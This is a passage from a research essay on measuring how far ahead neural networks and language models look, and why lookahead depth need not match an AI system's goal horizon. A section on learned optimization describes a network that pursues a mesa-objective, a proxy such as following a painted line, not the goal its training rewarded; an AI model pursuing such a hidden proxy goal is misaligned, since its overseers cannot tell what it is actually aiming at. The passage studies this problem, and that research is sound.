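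In other experiments, success depended on what the model was trained to predict. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models trained to predict up to four tokens at once failed on a larger star graph, and only a model trained to predict the order of the coming tokens solved it perfectly. According to *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026), ordinary next-token training can succeed if the model also has to predict the list of links, but this takes a lot of data. The failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan found is therefore not a fixed limit of next-token prediction.

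A different approach gives the network more computation before it answers. In *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) fed a network's final activations back into it six times, so it could run more steps in sequence by reusing the same layers, as the Sokoban agent does. They trained small networks to decide which of two points could be reached from a starting point, using problems of three to six steps, and then tested them on problems of seven to twelve. The networks with this feedback did best, and a network trained to write out its reasoning did worst.

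In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) also fed hidden states back into the network, but trained each one to predict a later token. Accuracy on full-size Sudoku puzzles rose from 12.5% to 35.5%. These two methods let a model work out more without writing it down, but they use several passes before an answer, so they don't increase the depth of a single pass.

Cheng and Zhang's study also shows that a task can easily require less lookahead than its designers intended. The researchers tried to remove all shortcuts, but the correct answer still tended to have fewer links pointing to it. The network that answered directly had been solving many of the problems partly by counting links, and its accuracy changed sharply when they reversed the link pattern without changing the correct answers.

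### Newer models

GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and there seems to be no published star-graph test of a newer model. The closest evidence concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later that year. Rohan Subramani asked Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, questions that chain several facts together, and told them to answer without reasoning. To answer one question, a model had to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time.

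Subramani then added steps by describing the starting point less directly:

| Where the question starts | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same capital, with the river identified as the longest through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm identified as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

He estimates that Astra can handle four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol two or three. He calls the study unsystematic, and it used only 24 prompts. A chain of facts also has no branches, and the answer comes at the end, so the test measures a series of look-ups rather than lookahead. But tracing a star graph backwards takes a similar series of look-ups, so the seven-step result is probably out of date for the strongest models.

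The reason for the improvement is unclear. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) cites a report that Astra runs through some of its layers more than once in a forward pass. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of computation in current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But if path merging can double a network's reach with each layer, doubling the number of layers could square that reach. Subramani suspects that repeating layers helps because it gives the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in the early layers.

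### Ability and habit

A required-depth test shows how far ahead a model can look when a task can't be solved any other way. A model that looks seven steps ahead on star graphs may look only one step ahead, or not at all, when it writes an email. The smaller Qwen-3 models, for example, often didn't use the mechanism they had for choosing "an".

The test can also underestimate a model. Random numbering removes the familiar patterns that may help a network look ahead in its own field. Leela's lookahead seems to depend on such patterns, and its strength at chess would not help it on a star graph. A failure may also reflect the training or the prompt, as GPT-5.4's improvement with three examples shows.

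The question also specifies the target, so a good score shows that the model can find a path to a given outcome, but not which outcomes it would look ahead to without being told. To learn that, researchers still have to examine and alter the model's activations while it works on ordinary inputs.

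## Turning the results into a lookahead depth

A star-graph test gives a depth directly, because the task fixes how many steps a model has to look ahead. Probes and interventions give an accuracy or effect for each distance into the future. To get one depth from these, researchers have to choose a unit, a starting point, a baseline and a threshold. Different sensible choices can give a depth of 3, 5 or 7 from the same data.

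### What counts as a step

In difficult positions, Leela's choice depends on the move it would make after the opponent's reply. Jenner and colleagues call this the third move, counting the present move as the first, but they also describe it as two turns ahead. If we count only Leela's own moves, it is one move ahead. If we count both players' moves and number the present move 0, it is two plies ahead, and the seventh move in Cruz's puzzles is six plies ahead.

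Plies, tokens, links in a graph and steps in Sokoban can't be converted into one another. Even within one field, a unit can vary in size. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) asked people to draw a path through a grid that collected every gem without visiting any point twice. They measured planning depth in gems, so a plan for the next five gems has a depth of five whether the gems are adjacent or far apart.

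In language models, the measured depth can depend heavily on where counting starts. One of the programming tasks in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* asks for the nth tetrahedral number, which is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Suppressing features for the "2" in this formula made the model start a different, incorrect program instead of opening a bracket at token 180. The earliest of these features was active at token 18, on the word "find". The "2" is about a dozen tokens after the bracket but more than 160 tokens after "find". Used depth should be counted from the bracket, because the intervention changed the model's choice to open it.

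### Three formulas

Let step 0 be the present output and step k the output k steps later. If a(k) is a probe's accuracy for step k and b(k) is the accuracy of a baseline for the same step, the normalised gain is

g(k) = (a(k) − b(k)) / (1 − b(k))

This has the same form as the skill score for star graphs, which used guessing as the baseline. For a chosen threshold τ, the decodable reach is

R(τ) = the largest k for which g(k) ≥ τ

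An alternative that needs no threshold is to add up the gains at all distances, counting negative ones as zero.

For used depth, let e(k) be the average drop in the log odds of the present choice when a researcher alters the representation of step k. Let c(k) be the average drop from a control, such as altering an unrelated square or adding a random vector of the same size. Then

U(τ) = the largest k for which e(k) − c(k) ≥ τ

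The threshold is now in log odds, so it isn't comparable with the one for probes. For the move two plies ahead in Leela, the patching results give 1.88 − 0.55 = 1.33, so this move would count with a threshold of 1 but not 1.5.

The effect of a distant step may pass through nearer ones. Cruz found that in some five-move puzzles, attention head L12H12 carried information from the fifth move's square to the squares of both the first and third moves. A researcher who held the third move's activations fixed would block the route through that move and might conclude that the fifth move hardly mattered. To measure the full influence of a distant step, researchers should alter only that step and let the change spread.

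Required depth is a property of the task:

Q = the smallest d for which some system limited to d steps of lookahead beats chance

A network that passes such a test must have a used depth of at least Q on those inputs, provided the task has no shortcut. The measured used depth can exceed the measured decodable reach, because information that a network uses must be somewhere in its activations, but a linear probe may miss it.

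### A worked example with invented data

The figures in this example are invented. A probe predicts a network's future moves with the accuracies below. The same probe scores 0.15 at every distance on a copy of the network with random weights. A separate program that sees only the board can predict the moves with an accuracy of 0.30.

| Step | Probe accuracy | Gain over 0.15 | Gain over 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
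| 1 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.06 | −0.14 |
| 7 | 0.17 | 0.02 | −0.19 |

The depth depends on the rule and on the baseline:

| Rule | Baseline 0.15 | Baseline 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| At least half of the possible gain | 3 | 2 |
| At least a tenth of the possible gain | 5 | 3 |
| Any statistically significant gain | 7 | 4 |
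| Sum of the positive gains | 2.7 | 2.1 |

The rule that accepts any significant gain is flawed because the depth it gives grows with the number of test positions. With n test positions, an accuracy near 0.15 has a standard error of about √(0.15 × 0.85 / n). If a gain has to exceed two standard errors, the same network gets a depth of 5 with 100 test positions, 6 with 1,000 and 7 with 10,000.

The sum has a natural interpretation. Imagine that on each input the network represents every step up to some depth D and nothing beyond it. The probe is always right up to D and does as well as the baseline after that. Its accuracy at step k is then

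a(k) = P(D ≥ k) + P(D < k) · b(k)

Putting this into the formula for the gain gives g(k) = P(D ≥ k). Summing these probabilities over all k gives the average of D, so the invented network looks 2.7 steps ahead on average and reaches the seventh step in about 2% of positions. But the same accuracies could come from a network that represents every future move vaguely in every position. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to check whether the probe is confident and correct on some inputs and uncertain on others.

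GPT-5.4's lookahead depth on star graphs ranges from four to seven, depending on the threshold. Calculated from the scores that Xu, Jettkant and Ruis report for each number of branches, its average skill without solved examples is 0.96, 0.86, 0.46, 0.19 and 0.09 at depths of three to seven. Its depth is therefore four if the threshold is an average skill of 0.5, and six if it is 0.1. The researchers' own rule gives five. At a depth of seven, the model solved about 167 of 500 graphs, compared with 138 expected from guessing. Luck would produce a gap that large less than once in 500 attempts, so a conventional significance test on the combined results would give seven.

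People also confuse average depth with maximum depth. Eluchans and colleagues cite older studies in which top chess players looked 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead on average and 6.8 to 9.1 at most. They cite another in which grandmasters averaged 13.8.

Reporting a whole curve is safer than reporting either figure. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) measures how likely a searchless chess network is to find a complete forced mate, separately for each length of mate. Further self-play training, with no limit on how far the network could drift from its original preferences, improved its chances on short mates but cut its chances on mates in five to 7% of their previous value. An average over all lengths could have hidden that loss. These results measure success rather than lookahead, but a single lookahead figure could hide a loss in the same way.

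### What pushes the number up or down

The choice of inputs may affect the measured depth more than the choice of formula. Suppose a network looks three steps ahead in a tenth of all positions and relies on rules of thumb in the rest. Its average depth is 0.3 over ordinary games and 3 over puzzles chosen because they need lookahead. Jenner and colleagues' puzzle filter was a good way to test whether Leela looks ahead at all, but it can't show how far ahead Leela typically looks.

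Leaving out failures also usually raises the measured lookahead depth, since a network may fail because it did not look far enough ahead. Results also depend on how unclear cases are counted. Nainani and colleagues exclude them from their statistics, and the programming tasks they classified as planning make up 54% of those with a clear verdict but only 22% of the total. Their method counts a feature as encoding a future token if that token is among the K tokens the feature promotes most, so a larger K would admit more features. The method also examines only a part of the network large enough to recover 60% of the original prediction, so it could miss a plan stored elsewhere.

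A probe trained only for preset distances cannot detect lookahead beyond the largest of them. If the invented experiment had stopped at step 4, the most generous rule would have given a depth of 4, and the sum would have been 2.5. When the gain is still above the threshold at the last distance tested, the depth is a lower bound, in this case "at least 4". The same applies, for example, to probes for the next four tokens in ordinary text.

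Predictable continuations, like those of the model that counts in twos, inflate decodable reach unless the baseline can learn from the same visible input. Researchers should also measure the baseline separately at each distance, because words don't always get harder to guess the further ahead they are. The last word of a couplet, for example, may be easier to guess than the words before it.

A single depth assumes that a network represents every step up to some point. Leela doesn't fit this, because patching revealed no separate effect of the opponent's moves. With the present move as step 0, steps 2 and 4 matter and steps 1 and 3 apparently don't. The depth is therefore 4 if it means the furthest step that matters, but 0 if it means the number of consecutive steps that matter, starting from step 1. Counting only the player's own moves removes the gap and gives a depth of 2. Probes show a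 milder version of the problem, since Cruz found the opponent's fourth move harder to decode than the player's fifth.

Language models probably often have gaps in the future words they represent. A model that has selected "rabbit" as its rhyme may not yet represent the words that will come before it. The distance to "rabbit" then measures how far away the target is, but the model represents only one future word.

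### Fitting a search model to behaviour

Psychologists can't patch a person's activations, so they estimate depth from choices. They write a program that searches ahead, adjust its settings until it predicts a person's moves as well as possible, and read off how deep it searches. If s_i is the position at the ith decision, a_i the chosen move, d the depth and w the program's other settings, the estimate comes from maximising

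Σ ln P(a_i | s_i, d, w)

The best-known example is *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023). Participants played a game like noughts and crosses on a 4-by-9 board, where the first to get four pieces in a row wins. The program scores a position by counting patterns such as three in a row. It repeatedly extends the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, discards moves that score much worse than the best one, and passes the scores back by minimax. After each extension, it stops with a fixed probability. Random noise and overlooked patterns let it make human-like mistakes.

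Depth in this program is the length of the best line in the finished search tree, not a setting, and it depends mainly on how long the search runs. According to *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, the average fitted search of 636 extensions corresponds to a depth of about five.

The fitted program predicted 40.8% of moves in games left out of the fitting. Players' estimated depth was between 4 and 6 steps, and it rose by about a quarter of a step with each of five practice sessions. It was also higher when players had up to 20 seconds per move than when they had 5, although they didn't play better. The estimate therefore seems to reflect how much players calculate, not just how well they play.

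The absolute depth is less certain than the changes in depth. It is higher than participants' own accounts and several earlier estimates. Van Opheusden and colleagues point out that their program often keeps searching after its decision has settled, and that it plans the later moves only loosely. A version that stops when further search is unlikely to change the decision gives lower depths. We can't determine from the participants' moves how readily the program should stop, but the effect of practice held across a range of stopping settings.

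Eluchans and colleagues' results on gem puzzles suggest that a person may not have one typical depth. They built eight versions of a planner that differed only in how many gems it considered, from one to eight. A puzzle's required depth was the smallest number of gems the planner had to consider to solve it. They compared the planners with the paths people drew before first turning back. When the puzzles were grouped by required depth, the planner that best matched people's choices in each of the eight groups was the one with exactly that depth. The deepest planner isn't always the most successful, because the shortest route through six gems may lead to a dead end that the shortest route through five avoids.

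Behavioural fitting would work on a neural network without access to its activations, but it assumes that the network searches. If a network played Nim by the binary rule, its moves would match those of a search to the end of the game. The fitting would then give a very large depth, though the network looks at most one move ahead. Van Opheusden and colleagues show that the fitting can separate greater depth from better scoring of the patterns in their program, but they can't rule out that people use other patterns. This is a much bigger worry for a network with millions of parameters.

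A cruder version of the method compares playing strength. *Learning to Play Othello with Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports games between a network that chooses moves without search and Edax, an Othello program with an adjustable search depth. The network won about six games in ten when Edax searched two plies ahead, lost more often than it won at three plies, and won about one in ten at five. It plays about as well as a search of two to three plies, but accurate evaluation of positions would produce the same result without lookahead.

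Depth can also be confused with preference. An agent in a maze that walks to a nearby exit may like that exit best, or it may have failed to find the way to a better one. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, therefore estimate an agent's rewards and its limits on computation together. They also let the amount of computation vary from one decision to the next:

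P(a | s) = Σ p(d) · P(a | s, d)

where p(d) is how often the agent uses budget d. On human chess games, the budget is the number of positions the search examines, and the estimates rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available. Yet the fitted model predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 42.1% for a network that imitated human players without search. Most of what makes these moves predictable can be captured without any search, which leaves little evidence from which to estimate its size.

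### Written depth and used depth

Language models that write out their reasoning are unusual because their search tree is visible and can be compared with their choice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had models play the same four-in-a-row game and used GPT-5 to turn their reasoning into trees. For the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, the deepest point of each tree was 1.78 plies ahead on average, ranging from 1.00 to 3.48 between models.

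The researchers then fitted several rules for choosing a move from the tree. One passed scores back from the deepest positions by minimax, and another scored only the positions immediately after each candidate move. The rule that scored only the immediate positions predicted every model's choices better. When the researchers fitted a rule that could mix the two, deeper positions received almost no weight.

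In three models, Chen and colleagues also deleted parts of the reasoning and let each model choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move, along with the final decision, changed the choice in 32% to 60% of turns. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences reduced this to between 2.5% and 4.5%, and restoring the deeper analysis as well made little difference.

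By this test, the models' used depth is about one ply, even where their written depth is two or three. The test may understate used depth, because a model could repeat some of the deeper analysis in its activations after the text is removed. The comparison with the human estimate of 4 to 6 is also loose, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because one figure comes from written text and the other from a fitted program. The models tested, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, are older.

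### Testing the measures on known depths

These problems would matter less if researchers could check their estimates against systems whose depth they already knew. For example, they could have a minimax program with a fixed scoring formula choose moves at depths of one to eight, train a separate network to imitate each version, and apply the same probes and interventions to all eight networks. A good measure should rise steadily with the depth of the search that each network imitates. The results would also show which threshold gives the most accurate depth, and how much individual estimates differ from the true depth.

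A network can imitate a four-ply search without looking four plies ahead, a problem that Leela's training also raises. One remedy is to test the networks only where searches of neighbouring depths disagree, and to supply a new random table of final scores with every problem, so that no stored rule can replace the search. Another is to set a network's weights by hand, as in Ma and Sojoudi's construction for graph search, which fixes the algorithm as well as the answers. The set should also include networks that use a rule with no lookahead, such as counting in twos. A sound measure of used depth should give zero for these networks.

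No published study seems to have trained networks to imitate searches of different depths and then tested whether probes or patching recover those depths. The closest studies infer depth by fitting models to behaviour. Jacob and colleagues simulated five maze-walking agents that searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, and their method recovered these depths almost perfectly from the agents' movements. But they gave the method the exact form of the agents' search and scoring rule, which nobody has for a trained network. Van Opheusden and colleagues also report that their fitting method reliably recovers planning depth, but this too assumes that their model is correct.

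Some existing systems could be used for part of the calibration. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), agents learned using a search limited to 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps, or with no limit. The depth made little difference to performance in most environments, and a limit of two steps gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. Performance is therefore a poor guide to these agents' search depth, but their networks would be useful to probe. The limit applies only to the search, and the network can still learn about later steps because a value function can learn their consequences over many rounds of training.

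*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes a model trained to write out search trees to a depth of one to three, as set in the prompt. Researchers could use this model to check a method like Chen and colleagues' on written reasoning, but the check would not measure lookahead in activations.

### What to report with a depth

For the invented network, a usable statement would be that its decodable reach is three plies after the present move, at half of the possible gain over a random copy's accuracy of 0.15, on 10,000 unselected positions, with distances up to seven tested. A reader could compare that with another network's figure, or see why the two aren't comparable. At a minimum, a depth figure needs these facts beside it:

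- whether it measures decodable reach, used depth, required depth or the depth of a fitted search model
- the unit, and whether the present output is step 0 or step 1
- the baseline or control, with its score at each distance
- the threshold and the number of test cases
- how the researchers chose the inputs, including any failures or unclear cases they left out
- the greatest distance tested
- whether the figure is a maximum or an average, with the full curve and any gaps
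- how much computation the system had, including repeated passes and written reasoning
- how the same method performed on systems of known depth, or that nobody has checked

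## Why lookahead depth and goal horizon can differ

Suppose researchers had measured a network's used depth without error and found that it was five steps. It would be natural to conclude that the network's goals also reach about five steps into the future. The argument runs as follows:

1. The network represents outcomes up to five steps ahead.
2. It uses them to choose what to do now.
3. So its goals reach about five steps ahead.

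Experiments have shown that a network can represent an outcome without using it, as Qwen3-32B does with the rhyme information at a line break. But even if the network uses everything it represents, the conclusion needs two more assumptions, both of which fail in simple cases. To infer that its goals reach no more than five steps, we have to assume that a system can aim only at outcomes it represents when it chooses. To infer that they reach at least five steps, we have to assume that a system is trying to bring about the outcomes it takes into account.

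### A reward a hundred steps away

An agent stands at the entrance to a corridor. If it steps left, it gets a reward of 1 and the episode ends. If it steps right, it begins a walk of 100 steps and gets a reward of 10 on the last one.

In reinforcement learning, designers often make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. A reward on the first step counts in full, so stepping left is worth 1 and stepping right is worth

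10 × γ^99

With a discount factor of 0.99, the far reward is worth about 3.7, so the agent should go right. With 0.9, it is worth about 0.0003, so the agent should go left. The choice changes at a discount factor of about 0.977.

An agent could work this out by imagining the whole walk, but it doesn't have to. It can instead learn a value function V, which gives the total discounted reward to expect from each state. An accurate value function satisfies the Bellman equation,

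V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γV(s′)]

where R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a and s′ is the state that follows. With one step left to walk, the value is 10. One square further back, with a discount factor of 0.99, it is 9.9, then 9.801, and so on to the entrance. If all the values start at zero, each round of updates carries the far reward one square further back, so the news reaches the entrance after 100 rounds.

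After that, the agent only has to compare 1, the value of the nearby reward, with 3.7, the discounted value of the distant one. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 compares 1 with 0.0003. Both agents look one step ahead, so an accurate test of lookahead would measure the same depth for both, even though the first walks towards a reward 100 steps away and the second takes the reward next to it.

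This works at any distance because the value of the next state already includes everything that comes later. Substituting the Bellman equation into itself gives

V(s) = R_0 + γR_1 + γ²R_2 + γ³R_3 + …

where R_k is the reward k steps later on the best route. The agent doesn't need to represent any of the states along the way.

Finding the value of one square in the activations wouldn't reveal the agent's goal horizon either. A value of 3.7 might mean a distant reward of 10 or an immediate reward of 3.7. But on the way to a single distant reward, each square's value is γ times the next square's, so a researcher who could read the values of several squares could work out the discount factor.

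The two agents would also behave differently if they had learned accurate values for corridors of many lengths. For a reward of 10, the agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would walk up to 230 steps, and the agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would walk up to 22. These distances depend on the size of the reward, and even the second agent would walk the full 100 steps for a reward of more than about 34,000. A goal horizon is therefore not a sharp boundary, and a test with small rewards could make it look much shorter than it is.

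### How much lookahead a distant reward requires

Like the invented corridor, many real training environments have distant rewards that take little lookahead to reach. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, studied 155 environments from Atari games and other common benchmarks. They chose or shortened these environments so that a computer could list every possible state, sometimes tens of millions of them.

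Their measure depends on a simple learning algorithm. At each point in an episode, it tries every sequence of k actions. It follows each sequence with m rounds of random play to the end, averages the total rewards, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average. If A is the number of available actions, the effective horizon is the smallest value of

k + log_A m

for which the algorithm has at least an even chance of finding the best strategy. It is roughly the number of steps that an agent has to search exhaustively if random play can judge the rest.

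In about two-thirds of the environments, the best action was always the one with the highest expected reward if every later action was chosen at random. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2.

One of their examples changes only the timing of the rewards. In the first version, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each correct action. In the second, it gets all the rewards at the end of the episode. The effective horizon is the same in both and barely depends on the length of the episode, because a round of random play with more correct actions still ends with a higher total. An agent can therefore learn to act for rewards at the end of a long episode with little search.

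The effective horizon concerns learning, though, not how far ahead a trained network looks. Suppose each square of the corridor had a side exit that ended the walk without a reward. After the first step, random play would reach the far end only once in 2^99 attempts, so the effective horizon would be about 100. An agent that had somehow learned the correct values would still need to look only one step ahead.

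Laidlaw and colleagues found that estimates based on the effective horizon predicted how quickly PPO, a standard algorithm, learned in each environment, with a rank correlation of 0.81. All the environments were deterministic, and the measure does not account for an algorithm's ability to apply what it learns in one state to similar states.

### One ply or dozens

Chess programs with very different lookahead depths can have the same goal. Stockfish may search dozens of plies ahead, while the program built by Ruoss and colleagues searches only one and relies on its network's estimates beyond that. Both aim for a result that may be a hundred plies away.

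An agent that looks d steps ahead and then relies on a value function gives each line of play the score

R_0 + γR_1 + … + γ^(d−1)R_(d−1) + γ^d V(s_d)

The last term accounts for everything after step d. In chess, the only reward is the result, so until the search reaches the end of the game, the score depends entirely on the value function. A program with a crude value function, like Shannon's count of material, must search deeply to avoid blunders, while one with a perfect value function would need to search only one ply. A network with shallow lookahead may therefore still have distant goals if its value function is good.

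Leela's goal horizon might be longer than its lookahead depth. The evidence for its lookahead becomes weak at the seventh move, but its training used the final results of games and so favoured moves that lead to wins long after that.

Still, a network may not pursue the objective it was trained on. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) distinguishes the base objective, which training uses to select a network, from the mesa-objective, which the network itself may search for ways to achieve. In its example, an agent earns rewards for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to look for doors or for red things, and nobody could tell which until it met a blue door.

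The same thing can happen with time. If a painted line led down the corridor to the far reward, training might produce an agent that heads for the reward, or one that stays on the line, which it can achieve at every step. To distinguish them, researchers could repaint the line so that it leads to a dead end. If the agent follows it, its goal was only one step away, although its training reward was 100 steps away. Leela's preference for safe positions, which seems to make it miss wins in the forgotten puzzles, may be a nearer goal of this kind.

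### Forecasts without preferences

The network trained by Ruoss and colleagues also shows that a system's goal can change while its lookahead stays the same. The network predicts the chance of winning after a move, and a separate program picks the move with the highest prediction, so the preference for winning comes from that program. If a programmer changed "highest" to "lowest", the program would play to lose, but the network's predictions and any lookahead inside it would be unchanged.

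Chess leagues used to send unfinished games to an adjudicator, who decided what the result would have been. A program could do this by searching 30 plies ahead. It uses this lookahead, since changing a position deep in the search could change its verdict. But its job ends when it gives the verdict. Nobody plays the moves, and the program does nothing to bring about the positions it searched.

The program would also have to represent two opposing goals, even if it only played White, because minimax looks for the best moves for both players. If researchers found a search inside a network, along with the outcome it favours, they would still have to check whose goal it was. This matters especially for language models, which learn to predict text about people with all kinds of plans. A model continuing a novel may represent a character's plan to take revenge in ten years' time, because it needs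 this to write the next line of dialogue.

Some tasks require a long calculation to produce an immediate result. To solve a seven-step star graph, GPT-5.4 has to trace a path of seven points, but it names only the first one, and the researchers can mark that answer at once. The depth here is the number of links in the path, which don't correspond to steps in time.

Even when the steps are real events, their number doesn't determine how long they take. Six plies may take a few seconds in a fast game and several weeks in a game by post. A goal horizon in the sense of Levin's cognitive light cone is a length of time, so researchers can't compare it with lookahead depth without knowing how long each step takes.

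### Many forward passes

A system can also look further ahead over many forward passes than it can in one. Language models that couldn't learn to search six steps internally solved 20-step star graphs once they could write down each point along the way. If a model can handle d steps in a pass and keeps the results, N passes could cover up to about N × d steps.

An AI agent can work towards a result several days away even if its language model looks only a few words ahead in each pass. Many agents consist of a language model inside a program that carries out the model's actions, gives it the results and calls it again. Suppose such an agent has to move a company's customer records to a new system by Friday. It keeps a file that lists the deadline and the twelve tables it has already moved. When the program next calls the model, the model reads the file and starts on table thirteen.

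To find out what such an agent is pursuing, researchers would have to alter its notes as well as its activations. For example, they could change the deadline to Monday or delete the list of tables, then see whether its behaviour changes. They can't assume that it follows what it has written. In Chen and colleagues' board game, the models wrote out moves two or three plies ahead but chose their moves almost entirely by the immediate consequences.

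### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how well AI agents handle longer tasks is the task-completion time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to do it. It then fits a curve for how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

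METR considers measurements above sixteen hours unreliable with that set of tasks, and measurements had reached about that level by May 2026. The estimates were already rough by then. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) that a systematic error in the human times could plausibly make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's November 2026 assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

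A time horizon of sixteen hours refers to tasks that take people sixteen hours. Agents are typically several times faster at the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't measure the total amount of work, so METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Difficulty doesn't rise evenly with the hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

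The time horizon still provides some evidence about goals. An agent that spends hours fixing a program, testing it and correcting its own mistakes is directing its behaviour at getting the program to work, so its goal horizon for that job extends at least to the end of the run. But that goal came from the person who set the task, and the agent may or may not have others that extend further. A short time horizon doesn't rule out distant goals. A simple script that renews a web address every year could keep a site online for decades, though each renewal would take a person only a minute.

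*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's No-CoT Time Horizon* also gives a rough estimate of how much a leading model can do without writing anything down. The researchers asked Astra for short answers with no chain of thought ("no CoT") and put its 50% time horizon between 8 minutes and 1 hour. Astra solved so many of their problems that they had to add ten imaginary sets of longer ones and assume that it would fail them all. One commenter argued that the data supported only the lower limit. Earlier models working as agents had already reached about sixteen hours, so writing and repeated calls probably extend what a model can do many times over, although the comparison is loose because the tasks were different.

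### Search and the objective behind it

A network's lookahead may also be evidence about its goals. If a network compares several possible futures and chooses between them, something inside it has to rank them. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for ways to do so. If a network searches ten steps ahead, scores the outcomes and acts on the best one, it has an objective that applies at least ten steps into the future.

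This supports only a minimum goal horizon, since the scores may come from a value function that accounts for much later events. This inference also requires more evidence than a lookahead depth. Jenner and colleagues tested only single lines of play, so their results don't show how Leela ranks different outcomes. The Sokoban agent does compare routes, but by the strength of their activations, which favours the route it completes first. That criterion helps the agent solve levels but doesn't describe what it is trying to achieve.

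Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system with an internal search will have a coherent objective. They call this assumption reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. Search doesn't seem necessary, because a stored value function can guide the corridor agent consistently towards a distant reward. It doesn't seem sufficient either, because the adjudicating program searches 30 plies ahead without trying to reach any of the positions it finds.

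### World models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a mathematical connection between goals and prediction. The proof applies to agents that can receive many different goals, each a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one room and then another. The theorem concerns n, the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle, and δ, its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If δ is 0.2, the agent succeeds at least 80% as often as the best possible agent.

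The theorem states that the agent's choices alone are enough to work out how its environment behaves. If an action leads to a certain result with probability P, an observer can estimate P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, suppose a door opens half the time when the agent pushes it, and δ is 0.2. The error is at most 0.25 if the agent can handle 11 sub-goals, and at most about 0.08 if it can handle 101. The observer gets the estimate by offering the agent pairs of incompatible goals, such as making the door open on more than six pushes out of ten, or on six at most. By varying the threshold of six and noting which goal the agent attempts, the observer can find the probability that the agent's choices imply.

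An agent that is good at many multi-step goals must contain a world model, meaning information for predicting what its actions will do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, although the estimates are less accurate.

The corridor agent doesn't contradict this, because it has only one goal, and a list of values for one goal doesn't have to contain a general model of the corridor. An agent that could handle any goal would need values for all of them, and together these would reveal how the environment works.

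Richens and colleagues also consider myopic agents, whose goals must be met immediately after their first action. They prove that even a perfect myopic agent's choices reveal nothing useful about the probabilities. But such an agent could still have a world model and use it to forecast, so the theorem doesn't provide a way to identify systems with only short-horizon goals.

The theorem also doesn't require lookahead in a single forward pass. The recovered model predicts one step at a time, and an agent might use that model only over many passes or might have compressed it into a value function. The number of sub-goals doesn't measure time either, since a sub-goal such as "eventually reach the engineer" has no deadline.

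Most importantly, the proof goes from goals to prediction, the reverse of the argument from lookahead. Richens and colleagues compare three problems. Planning works out behaviour from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning works out a goal from behaviour and a world model, and their own method works out a world model from behaviour and a goal. Measuring lookahead provides part of the world model, so researchers would still have to observe the system's behaviour across many situations to identify its goal.

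### How much the evidence should count

A lookahead depth can still make distant goals more or less likely. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a system has distant goals after a test are

prior odds × P(result | distant goals) / P(result | only near goals)

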